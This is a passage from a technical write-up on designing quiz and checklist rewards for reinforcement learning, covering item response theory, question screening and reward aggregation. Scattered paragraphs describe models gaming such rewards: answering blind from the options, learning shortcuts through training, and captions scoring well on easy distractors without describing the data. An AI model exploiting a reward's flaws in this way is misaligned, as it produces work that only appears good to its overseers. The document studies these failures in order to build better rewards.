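Adding options reduces the loss. When quality equals difficulty, a yes-or-no question keeps a third of the information and a ten-option question keeps 82%, if all the distractors are plausible. Letting the answerer abstain, as in *MaxIM*, also reduces the loss. It should bring the floor close to zero if the answerer abstains instead of guessing. Free-text answers also have a very low floor, but they are harder to mark.

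### Estimating the parameters

Nobody knows an item's difficulty or a rollout's quality beforehand, so both have to come from the same answers. Test designers call the estimation of the item parameters calibration. They start with a response matrix, which has a row for each examinee, a column for each item, and a 1 or 0 for each answer. Truong and colleagues used the expectation-maximization algorithm, which alternates between two steps:

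1. With the current difficulties, work out how probable each recorded answer is, averaged over the abilities that the test takers might have.
2. Change the difficulties so that the recorded answers become more probable.

The steps repeat until the estimates converge. The calculation can skip missing entries in the matrix, which is useful for quizzes with randomly drawn questions.

The scale is arbitrary. Adding 5 to every quality and every difficulty leaves all the pass probabilities the same. So does doubling all the qualities and difficulties while halving every discrimination, or reversing the sign of all three. Researchers usually fix the scale by giving quality a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the calibration population, and by requiring positive discriminations. A difficulty of 1 is then one standard deviation above the average quality of texts in that population.

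Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) point out in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that IRT parameters for AI systems depend strongly on which systems and benchmarks are used for calibration. Two calibrations can be compared only if they share some items. Caption quizzes for different images share none, because each image has its own questions, so the answers alone don't show whether one image has harder questions or worse captions. This matters less for group methods, which compare only captions of the same image.

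*Analyzing Force Concept Inventory with Item Response Theory* scales discrimination differently. It multiplies a by 1.7 in the formula so that the logistic curve nearly matches a cumulative normal curve. A discrimination of 1.5 on the scale used here would be about 0.9 on that paper's scale.

The number of responses an item needs depends on the number of parameters in the model. In the Rasch model, the standard error of the difficulty b is at best 2/√n, when the qualities of the n rollouts are known and all equal b. That is 0.71 for eight rollouts, 0.37 for thirty and 0.06 for a thousand. For human exams, *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) reports that calibration may require several thousand examinees per item and take months. Truong and colleagues dropped questions with fewer than 30 test takers, and most of their datasets had between 32 and 135.

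One training group is clearly too small to give reliable estimates. Yazdani and colleagues compared the pass rates of checklist criteria in separate sets of eight rollouts. Among criteria with pass rates between 10% and 90%, the rates in two sets correlated at only about 0.71, and the majority result differed between the sets for more than a quarter of the criteria.

Which examinees respond also matters. In the best design that *Parallel Optimal Calibration of Mixed-Format Items for Achievement Tests* gives for estimating difficulty and discrimination together, half the examinees have ability b − 1.543/a, where about 18% pass, and half have ability b + 1.543/a, where about 82% pass. If the guessing floor must be estimated as well, a third of the examinees should have extremely low ability.

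Without such examinees, the data provide very little information about the floor. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) tried several reasonable starting assumptions for an easy item from a law school admission test, and the estimated floor ranged from 0.32 to 0.82. For items that more than about 90% of people pass, it recommends setting the floor to one over the number of options or leaving it out. In the study of visual ability, a separate floor for each item also caused problems, so the researchers used one floor for all items.

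Quiz rewards have an advantage here because a designer can give the answerer an empty caption and count how often it is right, whereas it is hard to find a person who knows nothing about a subject. This count still misses cases where a bad caption is more misleading than no caption.

Language models can also replace people as test takers. If the policy answers the questions itself, the calibration can use responses from different models, as in the study by Truong and colleagues. If a separate answerer takes the quiz using the policy's text, the calibration needs texts from captioners or summarisers of different strengths, all read by the answerer that will be used in training. Rollouts from the policy alone may be too similar to show how steep an item's curve is. A calibration done before training can also go out of date as the policy improves.

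### Predicting difficulty from the question's text

Calibrating every question this way can take a lot of computation. With 75,000 images, five questions per image and 30 captions to test each question on, the answerer would have to produce more than 11 million answers before training could begin. If a model writes new questions for every prompt, there are no earlier responses to calibrate those questions with.

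The alternative is to predict difficulty from the question's wording. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) describes a 1981 attempt that used surface features of the passage, question and options to predict how many people would answer a reading question correctly. Newer methods use language models. *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026), for example, trains one to imitate students at several ability levels, then uses the simulated answers to draw the item's whole curve.

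Truong and colleagues use a simpler method. The language model Llama-3-8B turns each question into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that represents its content, and a weighted sum of those numbers gives the difficulty. The researchers chose the weights that made the recorded answers most probable, so they did not have to estimate each question's difficulty separately. They fitted one set of weights for each dataset and another for all the datasets together, with a short description of the dataset in front of each question.

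The predicted difficulties did about as well as individually estimated ones at forecasting answers and measuring the models' abilities. This also held for questions not used in the fitting, and embeddings from a different language model gave similar results.

They then trained a model to write questions of a chosen difficulty, rewarding it more the closer a question's predicted difficulty came to the target. After training, the model wrote 64 candidates each time, and the one with the closest predicted difficulty was kept. On new targets, the average error was 0.15, about a tenth of the error without this reward and search. But this error is based on the predictor's estimates, so a question would count as a success if its predicted difficulty were close to the target, even if the prediction were wrong.

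A partial check with real answers used AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark. The abilities of eight test models, estimated from generated questions, correlated at 0.81 with their abilities on the original questions. This suggests that the generated questions measure something similar to the originals, but it does not show that each question has its intended difficulty.

Yazdani and colleagues compared predicted and observed difficulties directly and found a weaker match. Their network takes a prompt and a checklist criterion and predicts the criterion's difficulty and discrimination. Across four datasets, the rank correlation between predicted difficulties and observed failure rates was 0.38 to 0.48. Correcting for noise in the observed rates raised this range only to 0.39–0.52, so most of the mismatch comes from the predictions.

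Predictions may be worse still on unfamiliar kinds of question. Zhou and colleagues tested a method in which a language model rates each question on 18 written scales for what it demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of a field. They found that predictors built on embeddings did worse than this method on new tasks and benchmarks. The method still has to learn from past results how the demands affect success, but the ratings mean the same thing for every task.

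Unlike a benchmark question, a quiz question about a rollout has a difficulty that depends on what rollouts usually mention. "What colour is the collar?" is easy if captions usually mention the collar and hard if they do not, and the wording gives little sign of which is the case. Showing the predictor the image as well might help. Adding the prompt made no difference to the average AUC for the checklist criteria, but that result may not apply here, because a criterion often describes the required content in full and a short question about a picture does not.

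A correlation of 0.4 or 0.5 is probably enough to spot many of the questions that are much too easy or too hard, but it is not enough to rank five questions about the same image reliably. Predicted difficulties therefore work best as starting estimates, to be updated as answers come in.

### What the models assume

All four models depend on three assumptions, and a quiz can break any of them.

The model has to describe a rollout's quality with a single number. A chart caption can be good on times but useless on values, like the quiz-trained captions in *LineupRL*. If half the questions are about times and half are about values, two captions with opposite strengths can get the same estimate.

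The assumption can be roughly right. Truong and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.83 with one ability per model and 0.87 with a separate ability for each dataset, so a single ability per model captured most of the pattern but not all.

Better rollouts must be more likely to pass every item. They are less likely to pass an item with a wrong answer key, because a good caption leads the answerer to the true answer, which the program marks wrong. In the study of visual ability, the researchers removed three items with negative discrimination, meaning that people with lower ability were more likely to get them right. A checklist can also contain conflicting goals. For example, a more thorough answer is more likely to mention every side effect but less likely to stay under 100 words.

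Item response models assume that, among rollouts of equal quality, passing one item does not make a rollout more likely to pass another. Psychometricians call this local independence. Asking several questions about one fact violates this assumption. Suppose a quiz asks what the dog is carrying, what colour the toy is and what shape it has. A caption that mentions "a round red frisbee" probably passes all three, and one that leaves out the frisbee probably fails all three, even if the captions are otherwise equally good.

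The extra questions then add much less information than the formula gives. For three questions with an information of 0.56 each, the formula gives a total of 1.69 and a standard error of 0.77. If the three answers are always all right or all wrong, the total is only 0.56, and the true standard error is 1.33. *CapRL* can produce an extreme case, because its program sometimes draws the same question twice for one caption.

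Calibration can make the problem worse. Results on the questions about the frisbee predict each other very well, which can lead the fitting procedure to overestimate those questions' discrimination. The estimated quality would then depend largely on whether a caption mentions the frisbee.

To test for such dependence, a designer can subtract the predicted pass probability from each result and check whether two items' remainders are correlated. Yazdani and colleagues did this with 48 rollouts per prompt. Their fitted quality accounted for 73% to 85% of the dependence between pairs of criteria, and most of the rest was between criteria with similar wording. The share of pairs with leftover dependence was 3 to 12 percentage points above chance among the most similar pairs and within one point of chance among the least similar. A designer can therefore find many of the likely duplicates by comparing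 the criteria's wording before collecting any answers.

Related questions that have to stay in the quiz can be scored as a single item. In *Deep Computerized Adaptive Testing*, Li, Gibbons and Ročková (2026) analysed 730 people's results on a cognitive test with 57 items, each made up of three related tasks. They counted an item as correct only if a person got all three tasks right. This removes the overlap within an item, but it treats two correct answers the same as none. Counting the correct answers would keep that difference, but it needs a model that allows more than two possible results per item.

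The other option is a bifactor model, which links every item to general quality and to a narrower factor shared with related items. Li and colleagues used one general factor and five narrower ones, for abilities such as working memory. In a caption quiz, the frisbee questions could share a factor, so that their agreement would not count three times as evidence of a good caption. But each factor adds parameters, and eight captions of one image are already too few to estimate a question's difficulty well. For most quiz rewards, it will be easier to ask about each fact only once.

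## Writing and screening the questions

A quiz reward for tens of thousands of images needs more questions than people can reasonably write, so a model usually writes them. Some of these questions have a wrong answer key, some give their answer away, and some can't separate good rollouts from bad ones. A designer can find most of these faults before training starts.

### Checking the answer key

A wrong answer key is worse than a vague question because it penalises good rollouts. *LineupRL* had many wrong keys and caught them by using code to check the keys against the data behind each chart.

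Code can't check a question about a photograph. Designers usually have a second model answer the question, given the image, and keep the question only if the answer matches the key. *CapRL* used Qwen2.5-VL-3B to check questions written by a 72B model from the same family. A small checker gets some hard but valid questions wrong, so those are discarded and the quiz becomes easier. Models from the same family may also misread an image in the same way and give the same wrong answer. A large checker from another family should reduce both problems, but it takes more compute.

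Some questions have two right answers. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, looked for these by showing three models the source, the question, the options and the correct answer. They flagged a question if two of the three models named another option that also fitted.

Teachers have written rules for multiple-choice questions for decades, such as making every distractor plausible and every option fit the grammar of the question. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) had language models apply 19 of these rules and compared the results with human labels. On questions from AI benchmarks, GPT-5 agreed with the human labels 81% of the time, while a program that always answered "no flaw" would have agreed 74% of the time. On questions from university exams, where flaws are rarer, GPT-5 reached 87% and the program 93%. It is therefore worth rechecking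 questions that a model flags, but deleting them all would lose many good ones.

### The no-text test

If a question asks for the colour of a fire engine, the answerer will probably say red whatever the caption says. The no-text test finds such questions by asking them without the rollout. *CapRL* combines this test with its key check. For a question q with key a, an image I and a filter model M, the rule is

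keep (q, a) if M(q, I) = a and M(q) ≠ a

so the model has to be right with the image and wrong without it. A single answer depends partly on luck, so in practice Xing and colleagues asked each question four times with the image and four times without, shuffling the options each time. They kept the questions with high accuracy in the first case and low accuracy in the second.

They also measured how much the filter helped by training one captioner on 20,000 samples with questions the filter had kept and another on 20,000 with questions it had rejected. The second captioner's captions scored 1.1 points lower on average across five benchmarks. On InfoVQA, the untrained model scored 40.2, the captioner trained on rejected questions 58.9 and the one trained on kept questions 60.2, so training on rejected questions still produced most of the improvement.

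Xing and colleagues attribute this to their strict filter, which also removed questions that leaked only a little. Group training probably helped too, because a question that the answerer gets right whatever the caption says wastes a place in the quiz but doesn't favour any caption in the group. A question that the answerer guesses correctly 60% of the time does more harm, because it adds random differences between the captions' scores.

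### How many blind tests a question needs

Suppose the answerer gets an item right with probability g when it has no text. If a single correct blind answer is enough to reject the item, the item survives n independent tests with probability

(1 − g)ⁿ

The last column of the table shows a different rule, under which each item is asked 20 times and kept if the answerer is right at most 8 times.

| Blind success rate g | Survives one test | Survives four tests | Right at most 8 times in 20 |
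|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (fair four-option item) | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.96 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.026 | 0.06 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.0001 | 0.00 |

One test lets through 40% of the items that the answerer can guess 60% of the time. Four tests catch nearly all of them but also reject two thirds of the fair items, because the answerer guessed right at least once. With more tests, this rule would eventually reject almost every item.

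Estimating each item's blind success rate and setting a limit on it works better than rejecting items after a single correct blind answer. If 70% of the generated items are fair and the answerer can guess the other 30% with a success rate of 0.6, then 19% of the items that survive one test are leaky. Requiring items to survive four tests reduces the leaky share to 3.4% but keeps only 23% of all items. Allowing at most 8 correct blind answers in 20 attempts reduces it to 2.5% and keeps 69%.

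Testing each question 20 times takes 7.5 million short answers for 75,000 images with five questions each. A designer can avoid most of these by testing every question a few times and continuing only with the unclear ones. Losing good questions may also do little harm. In *CapRL*, training with one question per image gave an average score of 48.0, compared with 48.5 with two or three and 40.6 without training.

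A strict no-text filter favours items whose keyed answer is surprising, and an answer can be surprising because the key is wrong. Suppose general knowledge leads the answerer to the true answer 60% of the time, and it otherwise picks evenly among the other three options. With the correct key, the item survives one no-text test with probability 0.40. If the key names one of the other options, the item survives with probability 0.87. The test therefore raises the share of wrong keys among the remaining items, so it needs a strong key check alongside it. An item with a no-text success rate far below the 25% expected from guessing is worth rechecking for the same reason.

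The tests are only informative if the answers can vary. If the option order is fixed and the answerer's output has no randomness, all 20 tests give the same answer, and the answerer's preference for a particular letter can decide the result.

The test should use the same answerer as training, since another model may know different things. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) gave five models 4,751 questions about images without showing them the images. At least one model was right on 46% of the questions. With one model left out, this share was between 38% and 46%, depending on which one. *CapRL* filtered its questions with a vision-language model but trained with a text-only answerer, so some of the questions it kept may have been easy for the answerer to guess.

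Refusals can also hide leaks. In that study, GPT-5.5 returned an empty response to 79% of the questions asked without images. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) found that models that refuse to answer without a video often answer after a slight change to the prompt. A refusal in the no-text test is therefore weak evidence that a question doesn't leak, especially if the training prompt tells the answerer to always pick an option.

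### How often models can answer blind

Recent models can answer a large share of published questions about images and videos without seeing them. *MMGist* (2026) sampled eight answers per question from models that received only the text. Their average accuracy was 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, and 51.2% on the university-level MMMU. In *Watch Before You Answer*, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 58% and 64% on three video benchmarks without the videos.

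High blind accuracy is avoidable. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) used questions written in several controlled phrasings, and the accuracy of six open-weight models fell to between about 1% and 9% without the image. Forced guessing among four options would score about 25%, so these results don't show that a multiple-choice quiz could get blind accuracy this low.

Language models can often answer multiple-choice questions correctly from the options alone. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave twelve models only the answer options from three benchmarks. All twelve scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on the school science questions of ARC. In one item about a heat-releasing reaction, the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. A model correctly picked the engine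 because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model got the item wrong.

The models also worked out the missing question. In a sample of correct ARC answers where the model had tried this, its guess matched the original question 83% of the time. *From Small to Large* (2026) found the same ability in medicine, where the strongest models could reconstruct about a quarter of the hidden questions from four options.

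Balepur, Desai and Rudinger argue that this kind of success isn't always a flaw, because a model that infers the question and answers it still uses the knowledge that the benchmark tests. That is reasonable when the goal is to measure the model. But a caption quiz is meant to measure the caption, so any correct answer that the answerer reaches without the caption is noise, even if its reasoning is good.

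Models can learn more shortcuts with training. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained the small model Qwen3-4B to pick the correct option without seeing the question. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, it reached 41% accuracy, compared with 23% for the same model without this training and 10% for random guessing. The trained model scored 93% on GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up version of the benchmark HellaSwag with fewer visible shortcuts, compared with 87% on the original.

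The relevant figure depends on whether a frozen model or the policy answers the questions. A frozen model can't learn the patterns, so its accuracy without training is the right measure of leakage. If the policy answers, training may teach it the patterns, and a no-text test on the untrained policy could badly underestimate leakage.

### Writing the distractors

Model-written options seem to leak the answer more than human-written ones. The model that Chandak and colleagues trained scored 39% on MMLU, whose questions come from human exams, and 61% on an imitation of MMLU in which a language model had written the questions and all the options. The two sets differ in more than their distractors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. But *BenchMarker* also found faults in MMLU-Pro, which added model-written distractors to make MMLU harder. Some of the new distractors were implausible,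 and others were correct answers.

*LineupRL* shows that a distractor can give the answer away even when nobody writes any text. The researchers first made distractors by shuffling, reversing, or cutting and pasting the true series. The scorer picked out the true series 72.5% of the time without the caption, probably because the altered copies looked unnatural. With real series as distractors, two other models scored between 18% and 29% without the caption, close to the 25% expected from chance.

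Distractors can be too easy to rule out even when they are real series. The researchers trained one captioner with random distractors and another with close distractors, whose mean, spread, minimum and maximum were similar to those of the true series. The caption scores below are averages over the two captioning benchmarks.

| Measure | Untrained | Random distractors | Close distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
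| Training accuracy (0 = chance, 1 = perfect) | – | 0.982 | 0.872 |
| Entailment | 0.324 | 0.354 | 0.506 |
| Identification | 0.650 | 0.704 | 0.797 |

Random distractors gave a higher reward but worse captions and 21% more forecasting error. Each setting had only one training run, but the differences are large and all in the same direction.

Part of the explanation is that the questions were too easy. An accuracy of 0.982 above chance means that the scorer was right almost 99% of the time, so nearly every caption in a group got full marks and the policy had little left to learn from. The questions also had a validity problem. A random series usually lies at a different level from the true one, so a caption could score well by giving only the approximate level. The reward therefore measured whether the caption stated the level, when it was meant to measure how well the caption described the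 whole shape. Close distractors share the level, so a caption has to describe the finer details to score well.

Distractors can also be too similar to the correct answer. *LineupRL* excluded any series that shared a stretch of more than 20% of its length with the true one, since a good caption might fit both. It also drew three distractors from the eight nearest series at every step, so that training wouldn't tailor captions to ruling out a fixed set. Raising the number of candidates from four to six or eight made entailment worse. The scorer made more mistakes with longer lists, which made the reward noisier.

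When a quiz has several questions about one source, the options for each question are plausible distractors for the others. Eltahir and colleagues combined the options of several questions about a passage into one list and had the model choose each question's answer from it. On QuALITY, a set of questions about long texts, this lowered the accuracy of Gemini 3.8 Flash from 0.955 to 0.923 and that of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B from 0.704 to 0.467. They attribute the drop to the models no longer being able to answer as easily by elimination. With only four options, a weak model can often rule out three poor ones without recognising the right one. Quiz rewards often use small answerers to save compute, so elimination could account for many of their correct answers.

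Pooling the answer options from several questions into one list wouldn't suit every quiz. If one question asks for a colour and another for a number, the answerer can sort the options by type, so the longer list doesn't make guessing harder. Each option can also be used only once, so one wrong match can cause another, and the answers are no longer independent.

### Item analysis

Some faults appear only when the answerer takes the quiz with real rollouts. Three statistics from classical item analysis can reveal them: the pass rate, the item-total correlation and how often the answerer chooses each option.

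An item's pass rate is the share of rollouts that pass it. It directly shows whether the item is too easy or too hard for the current policy.

The item-total correlation shows whether the rollouts that pass an item also do well on the quiz as a whole. For right-or-wrong items it is

r = (M₁ − M₀) / s × √(p × (1 − p))

where M₁ and M₀ are the average quiz scores of the rollouts that pass and fail the item, s is the standard deviation of the quiz scores, and p is the pass rate. A common rule of thumb is to drop items with a correlation below 0.2.

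Screening items by their correlation with the total score fails on a short quiz unless each item is left out of the total it is compared with. In a quiz of five uncorrelated, equally variable items, each item still correlates at 1/√5, or about 0.45, with the total because it is a fifth of that total. Screening also requires enough rollouts. With 40, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.16, so a cut-off of 0.2 would remove some good items and keep some useless ones. With 400, the standard error is about 0.05.

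Counting how often the answerer picks each choice helps explain why an item fails. Suppose the answerer reads 40 captions of a beach photograph and, for each one, answers "What is the dog carrying?" The table splits the captions by their score on the other questions.

| Option | Better 20 captions | Weaker 20 captions |
|---|---|---|
| Ball (key) | 5 | 9 |
| Frisbee | 14 | 5 |
| Stick | 1 | 6 |
| Newspaper | 0 | 0 |

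The key is probably wrong, because the better captions lead the answerer to "frisbee". The 35% pass rate alone looks normal for a hard item. The answerer never chose "newspaper", so the item really has three options and a higher guessing floor than its format suggests.

An item-total correlation measures how well an item agrees with the rest of the quiz, so it can be high even if the whole quiz measures the wrong thing. Nearly all the questions in the *LineupRL* quiz were about when something happened. A rare question about the height of a peak could correlate poorly with the others, and a rule that drops low-correlation items would then delete it, even though it tested something the others didn't. It is safer to decide first which kinds of facts the quiz should cover, and to compare items only within each kind.

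### Screening for discrimination

Benchmark builders often choose tasks because they are hard, varied or realistic. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) tried choosing them by how well they separate AI systems, though on judged benchmarks rather than quizzes. A judge model graded five systems' answers to 71 open-ended tasks from 0 to 5, and Anand kept the 38 tasks on which the variance between systems was at least 1.0.

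In a pilot with 15 systems, screening raised the variance between systems from 0.0027 to 0.6958. Anand relies only on the direction and rough size of this change, because the pilot was small and the two sets of tasks also differed in length. The difference was smaller but still large in the main study, where the variance was 0.456 on the screened tasks and 0.044 on MT-Bench, an established benchmark. The ranking of systems also varied more between the screened tasks, which cancelled part of the gain. Differences between systems accounted for a slightly smaller share of score variance on the screened tasks than on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark that had not gone through this screening.

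Choosing tasks on which systems differ and then finding that systems differ on them could be circular. To rule this out, Anand used a screening judge that took no part in the main study. The screened tasks had 3.2 times MT-Bench's share of system variance with judges from OpenAI, which also made the screening judge, and 3.8 times with judges from Anthropic, so the gain did not just reflect the screening judge's preferences.

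A quiz designer can't apply the variance rule directly. When marks are only right or wrong, variance is highest at a pass rate of 50%, which a question easily reaches if the answerer picks the answer by coin toss. The designer would have to ask each question several times per rollout and compare the average marks across rollouts, or use each question's correlation with the others.

The choice of examinees is a bigger problem. When Anand looked only at ten leading models, the share of variance due to differences between systems on the screened tasks fell from 16.6% to 1.9%. Rollouts in a training group may be even more alike. Captions from models of very different strengths are good for finding wrong keys and useless distractors, but the remaining items also need to be tested on groups of the policy's own rollouts to see whether they can separate them.

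## Combining the answers into one reward

Each rollout's quiz answers are marked right or wrong, then combined into a single number for the optimiser. *CapRL* uses the plain average. This is simple and needs no calibration, but two captions with equally many correct answers get the same reward, regardless of which questions were answered correctly. For a beach photograph, a caption that gives only the animal would get the same reward as one that gives only the name on the boat, although nearly every caption mentions the animal.

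An average also lets good results offset bad ones. Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra warn in *RVPO* that this can hide a critical failure, for example in safety. Their method penalises large differences between scores for different objectives.

Another option is to reward only outputs that meet every criterion. *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tried this on checklists with six combinations of model and dataset, and no model ended more than 0.2 points above its untrained score. Few outputs met every criterion, so most groups probably gave the policy nothing to learn from. Checklist rewards therefore usually assign points to each criterion and add up the points for those an output meets.

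### Estimating quality from the whole pattern

In September 2026, Yazdani and colleagues proposed replacing the sum with an estimate of quality. They tested their method, Rubric Response Theory (RRT), on checklist criteria that a model judged, not on quizzes.

RRT uses the two-parameter model with a slightly different curve:

P = Φ(a(θ − b))

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Its curve is much like the logistic curve but approaches 0 and 1 faster, so a very unexpected result counts as stronger evidence.

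Before any results come in, RRT assumes that qualities follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This assumption is the prior. The program then finds the quality θ that maximises

−θ²/2 + (sum of log P over passed criteria) + (sum of log(1 − P) over failed criteria)

The first term comes from the prior and favours qualities near 0. The others favour qualities that make the observed results probable. The reward is the θ at the peak, called the posterior mode. There is always exactly one peak, so the program can find it by repeatedly halving an interval.

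A frozen embedding model and two small networks predict each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from the text. Yazdani and colleagues first fitted the networks to stored judgments, which took between 1 and 8 hours on one GPU. Each training step then works as follows:

1. The policy writes eight outputs for each of 32 prompts.
2. A judge, GPT-5.5, decides for each output and criterion whether the output meets the criterion.
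3. The networks predict the difficulty and discrimination of each criterion.
4. The program finds the quality that best explains each output's results.
5. GRPO turns these qualities into advantages and updates the policy.

In the main version, the networks also learn from the new judgments at each step. All this adds about 0.1% to the time for a training step.

### A worked example

Suppose a quiz has three questions with discrimination 1 and difficulties −1, 0 and 1. The table gives the estimated quality of four captions under the logistic and Gaussian curves.

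| Caption | Plain average | Logistic | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes all three | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.07 |
| Misses only the middle question | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Misses only the hard question | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Misses only the easy question | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The last three captions get the same estimate under the logistic curve. With this curve, the order of the estimates depends only on the total discrimination of the passed questions, and every question here has the same discrimination. Difficulty affects only how far apart the estimates are for different totals.

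With the Gaussian curve, each result has the weight

a × φ(a(θ − b)) / (P × (1 − P))

where φ is the height of the normal curve. This weight is smallest when the question's difficulty equals the caption's quality, and it grows with the distance between them. At a quality of 0.35, the weights are 1.99 for the easy question, 1.62 for the middle one and 1.69 for the hard one. Missing the easy question therefore costs the most and missing the middle one costs the least. This is a little odd, since most teachers would find a mistake on the hard question the easiest to forgive.

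Passing one more question always raises the estimate. Difficulty can change the order of two captions only if each passes a question the other fails. In extreme cases, passing one hard question can outweigh passing two easier ones. With discriminations of 1, a caption that passes only a question of difficulty 4 gets a slightly higher estimate than one that fails it and passes two questions of difficulty 0.

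If a group consists of the three tied captions, the plain average gives no training signal. RRT's estimates differ by at most 0.12, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation and turns them into advantages of +0.94, +0.44 and −1.38. The policy then gets a full-sized update that depends entirely on the predicted difficulties. Those predictions had a rank correlation of less than 0.5 with observed failure rates, so RRT will break some ties the wrong way. RLOO would keep the advantages small.

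### How much signal the average loses

The theoretical case for RRT is a theorem about signal and noise. For any way of combining the results into a score, Yazdani and colleagues define

signal-to-noise ratio = (change in the average score per unit of quality)² / (variance of the score at fixed quality)

They prove that this ratio can't exceed the total item information. The only score that reaches the limit, apart from shifting or rescaling it, weights each result by

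(slope of P) / (P × (1 − P))

A result gets a high weight if it depends strongly on quality and little on luck. For the Gaussian curve, this is the weight from the worked example. This weight changes with quality, so if two items have different parameters, no fixed set of points is best at every quality level. RRT's reward only approximates the best score because it also includes the prior.

The loss from using a plain average can be tiny, though the theorem doesn't give its size. For the three questions in the example, the average reaches 99.6% of the limit at quality 0 and 98.7% at quality 1. Differences in discrimination matter more. If all three questions have difficulty equal to the caption's quality but discriminations of 0.5, 1 and 2, the average reaches only 78%.

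Under the same model, the expected plain average also rises with quality, so using it as the reward still favors higher quality, but with more noise. The theorem also assumes that the parameters are correct and that results are independent at a given quality.

One of the study's checks suggests that RRT improves the ranking of outputs only slightly in practice. Yazdani and colleagues hid one judgment at a time and predicted it from the output's other judgments. Across all criteria together, RRT's predictions had an AUC of 79.5%, compared with 69.3% for the average of the other judgments. But much of that lead comes from accounting for which criteria are hard. When they compared outputs on one criterion at a time, RRT and the average both had an AUC of 65.8%. Group training compares outputs for the same prompt, so the second test is closer to how the reward is used.

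In groups of eight, RRT reduced the share of tied pairs from 5.8% to 3.6% on a medical dataset and from 20.6% to 19.1% on a science dataset.

### Reweighting the sum

Other methods keep the sum but change its weights during training. One is POW3R, by Tyagi and colleagues. They first sampled groups of outputs for 1,300 prompts and found that 45% to 51% of the checklist weight was on criteria that either all or none of the outputs in a group met. Such criteria have no effect on the comparison within a group.

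POW3R multiplies each human weight by a factor based on how much the judgments vary within the group:

factor = 0.5 + 0.5 × (criterion's standard deviation / average standard deviation in its category)

The factor must stay between 0.67 and 1.5, and it moves only a fifth of the way to its new value after each pass through the prompts. Criteria are grouped by type into categories, such as visual reasoning or writing style, and every category has the same total weight. Suppose a category has two criteria with equal human weights. If half the outputs meet the first criterion and all of them meet the second, the first criterion's share of the category's weight gradually rises from 50% to 69%.

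Recomputing the weights with this rule widened the spread of rewards within a group by 25% to 37%. A wider spread alone doesn't change the GRPO update, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The update can change if the new weights shift the balance between criteria that vary, or between categories.

In training, POW3R beat a plain weighted sum in all six combinations of model and dataset, by 1.6 to 3.1 points averaged over three runs. Giving every category equal weight accounted for 0.8 to 1.7 points, and the changing factors added another 0.8 to 2.2. One model reached a validation score of 46% after 83 steps with POW3R and after 249 with the plain sum. The researchers measured validation scores only every 83 steps, so the threefold speed-up is approximate.

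Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Work*, drop the human weights. Their method, DIVA, weights each checklist item by its variance across the group. If p is the share of outputs that meet an item, the weight is essentially

p × (1 − p)

They report an 11.8% improvement in win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction following, and better results than existing checklist rewards.

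*CompoWorld* (2026) instead gives more weight to criteria that the policy often misses. Around step 110 of training, the policy's evaluation score was about 0.75 with this weighting and 0.70 without it.

Variance weighting goes against RRT's theorem. A criterion that half the outputs meet already contributes more to the differences between rewards than one that 90% of them meet. Multiplying by the variance counts that advantage twice. For two criteria with discrimination 1 and these pass probabilities, the fraction of the best possible signal-to-noise ratio is:

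| Weights | Share of the limit |
|---|---|
| Equal | 99% |
| POW3R's factors | 96% |
| DIVA's variances | 83% |

Like screening by variance, this weighting also favours criteria that the judge decides by coin toss.

But the theorem applies only when the criteria all measure the same quality. If the criteria are separate goals, changing the weights changes which goals the policy improves on first, which may explain why POW3R helped.

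### Training results

Yazdani and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B with each kind of reward on four datasets of prompts with checklists. The scores are the average percentage of checklist points earned, weighted by the original points.

| Training reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 70.0 |
| DIVA | 73.1 |
| Plain weighted sum | 73.8 |
| POW3R | 74.7 |
| RRT | 75.5 |

RRT gained 1.7 points over the plain sum. On the medical and science datasets, it helped most on criteria that the untrained model usually or often missed, with gains of 2.8 to 5.6 points. DIVA did worse than the plain sum, but this version used yes-or-no judgments, while the original method can use graded ones.

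The gain depended on the predicted parameters. Two other versions of RRT gave every criterion the same discrimination and took difficulties from observed pass rates. They scored 73.8 and 73.9, about the same as the plain sum. A quiz designer who can't predict or calibrate these parameters well therefore has little reason to expect an item response model to do better than the plain sum.

The results for the other two models are much weaker. Compared with the plain sum, RRT lowered the average share of criteria met by 0.2 points on Qwen3.5-2B and raised it by 0.1 points on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The average gain across all three models is about half a point.

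Each result comes from one training run. The researchers sampled three sets of outputs from every trained model. This reduces evaluation noise but doesn't show how much a second training run would differ. A gain of 1.7 points in one model out of three could be partly luck.

RRT's one consistent effect was to produce shorter outputs than the plain sum, with a lower median length in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. On Qwen3.5-2B, median length grew by 22% with RRT and by 134% with the plain sum, while the scores were almost the same.

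### Which errors each reward can handle

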